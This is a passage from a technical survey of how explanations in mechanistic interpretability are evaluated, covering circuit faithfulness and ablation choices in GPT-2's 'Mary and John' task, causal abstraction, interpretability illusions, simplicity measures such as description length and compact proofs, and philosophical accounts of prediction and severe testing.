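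The full circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Every component passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were weaker. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the researchers sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when the researchers added components to K one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, they found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09. That is nearly as large as the model's entire score, so by their hardest test the explanation was missing something important.

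A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that work against the answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It scored better than the full circuit on the first criterion, even though it left out heads that the model falls back on. Choosing between the two circuits by that score alone would therefore mean choosing the less complete explanation.

Later researchers turned such criteria into statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied these tests to six published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

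### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They can set a component's activity to zero, replace it with an average, or patch in its activity from a different input (also called resampling). They can remove whole components or only particular connections between them, at every token or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

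They then rescored the circuit for the "Mary and John" task. Removing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, and resampling activations gave lower scores than averaging them. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did, and others scored below zero. The combination that best represents the original hypothesis, which specifies connections at particular tokens, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit usually failed to match the model.

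A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, both come to 2.5 and the circuit scores 100%. If we score each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues used the second and got substantially higher figures. Their scores also varied widely across prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit performs the task about as well as the model on average, but its performance differs from the model's on many individual prompts. If the circuit is meant to explain how the model handles this kind of sentence, these differences are a worse failing than an average of 87%.

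Some of the disagreement can be explained, most clearly in a network whose algorithm we already know. Tracr compiles programs into the weights of tiny transformers. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The connection from the input to its one working attention head supplies only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling the connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection look unnecessary, while setting it to zero destroys the positions and makes it look essential. In earlier tests on such models, three automatic circuit-finding methods all seemed to make mistakes, but the methods used resampling, while the list of correct connections was based on ablation to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three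 methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

So different ablations can test different things. Setting components to zero tests what the model needs in order to say "Mary" at all, including whatever makes it output a name. Replacing them with their average over sentences with other names tests what makes it say "Mary" rather than "John", given that it will say some name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task can't be separated from the ablation, and ask researchers to state exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform. This is a reasonable answer for the choice between zero and average, but it doesn't address the spread across prompts.

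### Testing what the components compute

The circuit criteria test which components matter, but not what they do. Swapping the labels of two groups of heads in the "Mary and John" circuit would leave all three scores the same. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing test the labels too.

In causal abstraction, the explanation is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables, and the claim is that interventions on the algorithm and on the network have corresponding effects. Take a task that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use to study the method. The input has four items, and the right answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in whether they match. A proposed algorithm computes a variable L (do the first two items match?) and a variable R (do the last two match?), and answers "yes" if L and R are equal. The test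 goes like this:

1. Say where in the network each variable is. For example, L might be a certain direction in the activations of layer 1.
2. Choose a base input, such as square, square, circle, star. Here L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
3. Choose a source input whose first two items differ, such as star, circle, heart, heart. Here L is false.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if L had its value from the source. L and R would both be false, so the answer would be "yes".
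5. Run the network on the base input, patch in the part of its activity identified with L from the source run, and see whether the network also answers "yes".

This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree, a proportion called interchange intervention accuracy.

Step 1 used to require guessing the location. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who guess wrong may miss real causal structure. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses training to search for the directions in activation space that make the patched network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. This is convenient, but researchers then choose the location by its success on the same kind of test that is supposed to justify it.

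Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by changing the activations that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis about a network defines which activations can be resampled without affecting behaviour. Suppose a component supposedly carries only the answer to "do the first two items match?" On the input square, square, circle, star, we should then be able to replace its activation with its activation on any other input whose first two items match. If a component supposedly plays no part, its activation can come from any input. Researchers make all the replacements the hypothesis allows, working back through the network from the output, and check whether the behaviour stays the same. If it changes, the behaviour depends on something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

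In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate claims about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. This comes closer to testing the internal steps than any of the circuit criteria. But the full method treats each path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues say it is often intractable in practice.

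Causal scrubbing also can't be the only criterion. The hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the input permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. A complete record of the network's arithmetic would get a perfect score for the same reason.

### Patches that work by an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the output as predicted even when the patched direction doesn't carry the information.

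Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and then computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network computes its output from the third unit alone. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

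Running the network on 3 gives hidden activations (3, 0, 3), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first changes the output from 3 to 5, as it should. We could instead patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. The activations become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This patch also produces the right output, although neither of the units it changes plays any part in how the network normally copies its input.

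Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model has a signal for whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. They used DAS to look for this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes almost nothing to the task according to the earlier circuit analysis, and in the residual stream just after that layer, which the signal has to pass through. They then measured the percentage of the correct name's lead that each patch removed. At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead.

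| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The bottom row is their main check. When they remove the part of the direction that can't influence the output, most of the effect disappears in the MLP, as it would in the toy network, but nearly all of it remains in the residual stream. They regard the residual stream direction as a faithful representation of the signal and the MLP direction as an illusion. They also expect such illusions to be common, because an MLP has many directions with no effect on its output (at least three quarters of the dimensions in this case).

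Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some force. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial. If we describe the same three hidden units in rotated coordinates, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the others become a disconnected and dormant pair. They answer that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Whether that matters depends on whether a model's components are its real parts, which the patching experiments can't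 settle.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so whatever effect it has comes from the network. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

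The toy network follows this rule exactly. Patching from 5 into 3 along the combined direction raises the output by 2. Patching along the remaining direction within the first two units (the first minus the second) lowers it by 2. If we treat those two units as a component and copy both, the output doesn't change. The same comparison reveals the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, where patching the direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%.

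Large excesses like this are the normal result of DAS. In maps of six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The cause is largely the training objective, which normally keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input, but this objective produced median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the same initial directions to match the effect of changing the input, the median result was within 3% of that effect.

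A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the information, even though benchmarks have ranked methods by effect size. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a somewhat inflated effect, 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state, but it isn't an illusion, because the whole state's effect is also large. The 4,300 locations where the learned direction had a significant positive effect but copying the whole state did not are more worrying, though most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. This may not matter to someone who wants to steer the model, but anyone studying how it normally works should report the effects of both the direction and the whole state.

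### A mapping that can match anything

DAS looks only for straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and many researchers doubt that networks store everything this way. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

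Their main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some state that would produce it. Roughly, the mapping can then act as a lookup table. It recovers the whole input from the activations and computes any variable in the algorithm, even if the network itself never computes that variable. After an intervention, it chooses activations that lead to the required answer.

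This happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia, a family of small language models, with a version of the "Mary and John" task. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the matching-pairs task, the apparent location of the network's variables depended on the kind of mapping. Simple linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, but the difference vanished with flexible mappings. One proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every mapping they tried, but they attribute this to a mapping that wasn't powerful enough.

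The obvious reply is to allow only certain mappings, most simply linear ones. In the largest Pythia model on which Sutter and colleagues trained mappings, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, whereas an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect from the start. They say this inclines them to favour linear mappings, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, though, a linear mapping will miss it, and researchers may reject a correct explanation. Linear mappings can also mislead, since Tanyel and Ayvaz got their inflated effects with single linear directions.

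A second reply is to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small networks trained to read a variable from activations, and never agreed on the right balance. A third reply is to test the mapping on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed, as something like a lookup table would. This reply is the most useful because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores information. It isn't a complete defence, though, since other flexible mappings in the same research did work on unseen inputs.

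The theorem shows that a high causal abstraction score can be evidence about the network only if there is some limit on what the mapping may do. That limit is an assumption about networks, so it is part of the explanation and should be open to criticism like the rest of it.

### Attention heads whose roles did not transfer

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) examined whether several imperfect tests together are enough to support claims about the roles of attention heads, such as that a certain head makes the model add. It used three language models with seven or eight billion weights each (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five kinds of short problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and times.

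The first three tests are common in the field. Necessity means that removing the head hurts the model's performance on one kind of problem much more than on the others. Decodability means that a simple classifier can predict the kind of problem from the head's activity. Reversal means that restoring the removed head's original activity on the same prompt repairs the damage. Quirke's fourth test is transfer. If a head's activity represents "add", moving it from a prompt that asks for addition into a matching prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

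Transfer needs controls, because moving activity between prompts can disturb a model in many ways. Quirke also patched from prompts that required the same operation as the target and from prompts that had the same answer but required a different operation. A transfer counted only if it had a larger effect than the controls and changed which answer the model ranked higher.

His main example is a group of five heads in Qwen for adding and subtracting times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of problem. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, these results make it a strong candidate for a head that represents the operation. Moving its activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition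 answer by 1.209. But in a control, activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch had moved something general about the prompt, and without the control it would have looked like evidence that the head represents the operation.

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and restoration repaired between 82% and 104% of the damage. All eight failed to transfer. In five cases the effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction, and in the other three the controls moved the scores about as much.

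Quirke acknowledges that the result has limits. He ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems of each type, and much of the table reports single estimates without measures of uncertainty. The test may also miss a transferable state even if there is one. It detected a known task representation in Qwen when the prompt left the task unclear, with injection raising the success rate from 27% to 80%. But injecting the same representation had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, as the prompts in the main experiment do. Of three tiny networks trained on addition and subtraction, only one formed a compact state that could override the prompt, and the method found it.

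Redundancy might also explain some of the failures. A subtraction prompt still contains the instruction to subtract, and unpatched heads can still respond to it. If heads A and B both represent the operation and we patch only A, the model may go on subtracting even though A's patched activation does represent "add". Patching sets of five heads makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because other heads or the MLPs could carry the rest of the signal.

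The negative result therefore shows that necessity, decodability and reversal, even together, aren't enough to establish that a head has a role in choosing the operation, though these heads may still have one. A head that only keeps the prompt's context intact could pass all three tests. Saying "this head represents addition" also makes a claim about what would happen in a different prompt, and that claim had no support in the cases Quirke examined.

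## Simplicity and how to measure it

Researchers usually weigh an explanation's faithfulness against its simplicity, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic would always score best on faithfulness alone. But which explanation scores best overall depends on how they measure simplicity.

### Three measures that disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity, and on each a lower value means a simpler explanation. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation proposes, such as features or attention heads. Conciseness is description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation in a given code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation.

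The easiest way to measure an explanation's simplicity is to count the entities in it, but the result depends on what we treat as one entity. An attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights and an MLP neuron has about 1,500, yet each adds one to the count.

SAEs show how the measures come apart. Suppose one SAE has a dictionary of 1,000 entries and uses 10 of them to reconstruct the activations at a token. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 entries from 1,000, so naming the right set takes log₂(2.6 × 10²³), or about 78 bits. Another SAE has 1,000,000 entries and uses only 8. It is sparser, but naming 8 entries out of 1,000,000 takes about 144 bits. (Both figures ignore how active each entry is.)

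Over 1,000 tokens, naming the active entries takes about 78,000 bits with the small dictionary and 144,000 with the large one. But suppose the first token activates entries 1 to 8 of the large dictionary, the second activates entries 9 to 16, and so on. A program of about fifty characters, or 400 bits, can then print the whole list. If the small dictionary's list has no pattern, no program much shorter than 78,000 bits can print it. The large dictionary is then simpler by number of entities and by shortest program, but more complicated by description length in the plain code.

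No general procedure can find the shortest program that prints an explanation, so in practice researchers only have an upper limit on its length. That length is also a poor guide to how hard the explanation is to read. A program that contains the network's weights and a million prompts can print every step of the network's arithmetic on those prompts, and it is far shorter than its output. By this measure, the complete record is hardly more complicated than the network itself.

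### Description length instead of sparsity

Standard SAE training rewards sparsity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing SAEs by description length instead. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. We send the decoder once, and then for each token we send the active entries and their values. With enough tokens the cost of the decoder becomes negligible, and the cost per token is at most roughly

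L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits per value and D is the size of the dictionary. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry would ever be active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but this seems to be a slip, because it multiplies the 7 bits by log₂ D (about 1,999) where their formula adds them. The sum is about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's description, but by much less, and shorter than sending the activations directly. The dictionary is absurd because of its size, which the description length per token doesn't include.

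"Interpretability as Compression" argues that description length solves two problems with sparsity. The first is that sparsity rewards memorisation. The paper compares SAEs that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had dictionary entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

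The other problem is that large dictionaries split features unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. An SAE could have one entry for each, or it could have three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry version is always sparser, with an average of 0.19 active entries instead of 0.20 in this case. But if we code each entry's presence separately, the three-entry version takes 0.954 bits per token instead of 0.938, so the two-entry version has the shorter description. If A and B instead occur together 9% of the time, the three-entry version takes only 0.598 bits, and splitting is worthwhile. Unlike sparsity, description length therefore gives a sensible rule for when a combination should have its own entry.

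Description length also favours hierarchies, such as a "bird" entry that can be active only when an "animal" entry is. Sparsity never favours them, because a bird activates two entries in the hierarchy instead of one.

In addition to a short description, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each feature separately, and that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations. Without these requirements, a code could make the description very short by mixing features so that they can't be understood separately. Their main experiment used images of digits, so it is weak evidence that the shortest description of a language model's activations would be the most understandable.

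### Turning an explanation into a proof

An SAE describes activations but not how the network computes them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how simple an explanation of the computation is. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

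They turn this explanation into a proof as follows:

1. State the claim that the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs is at least b.
2. Use the explanation to write a program that calculates b from the model's weights without running every input. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst case.
3. Prove on paper that, whatever the weights are, b can't be higher than the true accuracy.
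4. Run the program on the model. The proof is the argument on paper plus a record of this run.

Almost all of the proof's length is the record, so Gross and colleagues use the number of arithmetic operations to measure it. Fewer operations mean a simpler explanation, and a bound closer to the true accuracy means a more accurate one. They tried 102 proof strategies, of which three show the trade-off:

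| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on a theorem about this kind of model. If the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it is also right on inputs that mix them. The program therefore checks roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴, and it saves much more work by calculating shared quantities once. The sub-cubic proof checks only pairs of numbers and assumes the worst case for the third.

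A low accuracy bound, such as 70% for a model that is almost always right, should be compared with what we could prove without understanding the model, as Gross explains in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025). We could prove 50% accuracy just by running the model on half of the inputs. Proving 70% that way would take about 99 trillion operations, which the explanation reduces to 2 million.

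There is also some evidence that the bound measures faithfulness. The explanation treats attention as depending only on the size of the number, which is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for the models that the explanation fitted better, although the relationship was loose.

The method has not scaled because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A trained network contains many small leftover effects that roughly cancel. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 1. Later steps can multiply the excess. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became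 useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel. If so, a long proof may mean either that researchers have missed a mechanism or that there isn't one.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later extended the method, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, to an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. They obtained an informative bound on the MLP's output without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to check an explanation of networks whose workings earlier researchers had disputed.

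People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is an SAE that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. Much of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

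Gross and colleagues suggest another response to noise, which is to give up certainty and estimate what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights, and gets good estimates with less computation than running the network on samples. The result is encouraging, but these networks are untrained, so it doesn't yet show that the approach can handle learned structure and noise together.

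*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) provides formal guarantees without using compact proofs. It sets an upper bound on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the real activations anywhere in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases. Retraining an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 to lower this bound reduced it by about 90% and also reduced the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 13.9. Simplicity and faithfulness therefore don't always trade off in practice, because an existing explanation may be worse than necessary on both. But only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20 under paraphrase, and each guarantee covers only one layer.

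### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and compact proofs measure the simplicity of an explanation after someone has chosen what to decompose. Parameter decomposition uses simplicity to find the parts, and looks for them in the weights instead of the activations. In the original version, by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, each part (or component) is a full set of weights for the network, most of which may be zero. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions:

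- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little machinery as possible.

Faithfulness here means matching the network's weights, which is stricter than matching its outputs, since different weights can produce the same outputs. Braun and colleagues measure the complexity of a component by the rank of its weight matrices. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction, and each further independent direction raises the rank by one. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one takes 2,000 numbers to specify, compared with 1,000,000 for an arbitrary matrix. For each input, they want the total rank of the matrices in the active components to be small, though in practice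 they minimise a smoother quantity that behaves similarly.

Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are all necessary. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and minimal, but not simple. Splitting the network into individual weights gives very simple components, but almost every input needs a huge number of them. Without faithfulness, training could produce a small, simple network unrelated to the real one. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

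*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute the method needs by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces from the start. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is on each input, and training tests these predictions by randomly ablating the pieces it rates as unimportant. Because every piece has the lowest possible rank, the new version has no separate simplicity term. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted it to transformers.

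Dropping the simplicity term turned out to be a mistake. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix. They saw signs of this in their decompositions, where one piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so they added a penalty that encourages each piece to be important on as few inputs as possible.

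Bushnaq and colleagues also made the ablation test harder by requiring the output to stay the same when they ablate any combination of the unimportant components, fully or partly. This rules out a decomposition that is just a lookup table, with a separate component for every training input and weights chosen to give the right output for that input. Such a decomposition uses one component per input and matches the network perfectly, but it fails the test because leaving in the components for other inputs changes the output. Nobody can try every combination, so the researchers search for the most damaging ones.

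They used this version on a language model with 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. With only those pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training computation, so the short description loses a good deal of the model's performance. It also fails the harder test if the search is long enough. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

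Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what an MLP does. They counted the active parts in three ways, and each time their method gave better predictions for a given number of parts. The advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods for the same objectives, although their method coped better with objectives it wasn't trained for. They admit that they have no principled measure of how simple a part's computation is. Even a short list of the weights that matter may need a long explanation of what the network does with them.

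### Is a simpler explanation more likely to be true?

Description length depends on the language used, which is one reason to doubt it as a measure of simplicity. We could invent a language that gives even a very complicated explanation a one-letter name. The standard reply is that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. This bound is enough to rank two explanations that differ by millions of bits. But a translator can easily take thousands of bits, and the explanations researchers compare may differ by only a few hundred, so the choice of language could change which one is shorter.

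The addition network that Yip and colleagues studied shows how an explanation's length depends on the concepts available. They found that its MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This explanation is short for someone who knows calculus. Earlier researchers had described the same MLP by listing its output for every input. The network was just as simple then, but the shortest available explanation was much longer. A reasonable precaution is to fix the language before comparing explanations and to count the definitions of any new terms toward each explanation's length.

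An explanation can also be short for a machine but hard for a person to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* therefore splits description length into two: the length needed to describe the parts and how they are connected, and the length needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. A new decomposition that saves 500 bits on the first but adds 700 to the second is a worse explanation. However, only the first length is easy to calculate, and researchers mostly minimise that one.

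They can defend this by assuming what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the view that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitably intelligent system. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proves that compression always improves an explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that people find easier to interpret. But we have to know which decompositions people find easier to interpret before we can choose the code. The proof makes the assumption explicit but gives no evidence for it.

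Even a perfect measure of simplicity would not show that networks have simple mechanisms. The usual training objective has no term for the number of mechanisms or the length of their description, although the need to generalise may favour compact ones. There is good evidence of simple mechanisms in small models. In all 151 models that find the largest number, the main pattern in the attention calculation was hundreds of times stronger than the next. But the same models contain the noise that spoils the proofs, and Gross and colleagues found no short account of how the head copies numbers. GPT-2 small has backup heads that the shortest circuit for the task would leave out. These results suggest that a trained network often has a simple core with a messy remainder. If so, the simplest explanation may describe the core roughly correctly but be wrong about the network as a whole.

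Sharkey tells Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he hasn't made up his mind, but that even a hand-designed network may have no "ground truth" explanation, only equivalent descriptions of which we prefer the shortest. If so, being shorter wouldn't make a description more likely to be the true one. This is plausible for descriptions that really are equivalent. But when two explanations predict different results for the same ablation, at most one of them can be right, and it may be the longer one.

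The best argument for simplicity makes no assumption about how networks are built. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simpler theories are less likely to overfit, or fit accidents of the data as well as its real pattern. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, in which a theory's score is the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable constants. Under fairly general conditions, this score estimates how well the theory will predict new data from the same source. If one explanation of a neuron's activity has 5 constants and a log-probability of −120, and another has 50 constants and −90, their scores are −125 and −140, so we should expect the simpler explanation to predict better even though it fits worse.

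This is a good reason to distrust an elaborate explanation fitted to a few dozen prompts. But it applies to simplicity measured in adjustable constants, not in entities or bits, and it suggests that the simpler explanation will predict better, not that it is true. The simpler explanation's advantage also shrinks as data accumulate. With ten times as much data and the same fit per observation, the scores would be −1,205 and −950, and the more complicated explanation would have the better score. Researchers can usually record as many activations as they like, so they rarely need simplicity to guard against overfitting. They can test both explanations on inputs not used to construct them.

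## Predictive power and tests that an explanation could fail

Anyone with enough freedom to adjust an explanation can make it fit the cases used to construct it. Philosophers call this accommodation and contrast it with prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the early literature called an empirical consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it.

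Suppose a researcher reads ten passages on which an SAE latent is active and notices that they all mention rivers. The description "active on mentions of rivers" fits all ten, but the researcher chose it to fit them. If it also correctly predicts which of a hundred new passages activate the latent, that is much better evidence for the description.

Philosophers disagree about why prediction should matter, and Douglas and Magnus survey the debate in *State of the field*. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that whether the theory or the evidence came first makes no difference in itself. This seems right for interpretability. Activations recorded before a description was written can test it as well as activations recorded afterwards, as long as nobody used the earlier ones to choose the description. But if researchers adjust the description after seeing the results, they can't use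 the same results to test the new version, which is one reason to fix tests in advance.

### Similar, shifted and adversarial inputs

Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the inputs used to form the explanation, and some false explanations predict the model's behavior on both perfectly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" might respond either to doctors or to males. The model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an objectionable bias, only if the neuron responds to doctors. More sentences of the same kind would not help us decide between the two explanations, but a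 sentence about a female doctor might.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a real model. Researchers identified a "refusal" feature from activations on chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

A still harder test is an adversarial one, in which someone searches for inputs on which the explanation fails. This can be unfair if the explanation was never meant to cover those inputs. An account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John isn't refuted by its failure on French poetry. But someone who wants to rely on an explanation for safety needs to know where it fails, and a random sample may contain none of the inputs that matter.

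### Falsifiability and severe tests

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that explanations make testable predictions goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that every scientific statement about reality must be falsifiable. But a statement can be falsifiable without having been tested well. For example, "this neuron is active on text about sport" is falsifiable, and a researcher might test it on twenty English passages about sport and find the neuron active on all of them. The statement would pass that test, but so would "this neuron is active on English text".

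The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that, at a minimum, we don't have evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it could be false. If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Her full requirement, as worded in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), is that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis passes a test that probably would have found evidence against it if it were false.

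Popper also used the word "severity", but Mayo (2006) says that he never adequately defined it because he relied on deductive logic. We can deduce that a theory with a false consequence is false, but deduction alone doesn't give us the probability that a false theory would pass a given test. We need that probability to know whether passing is strong evidence for the theory.

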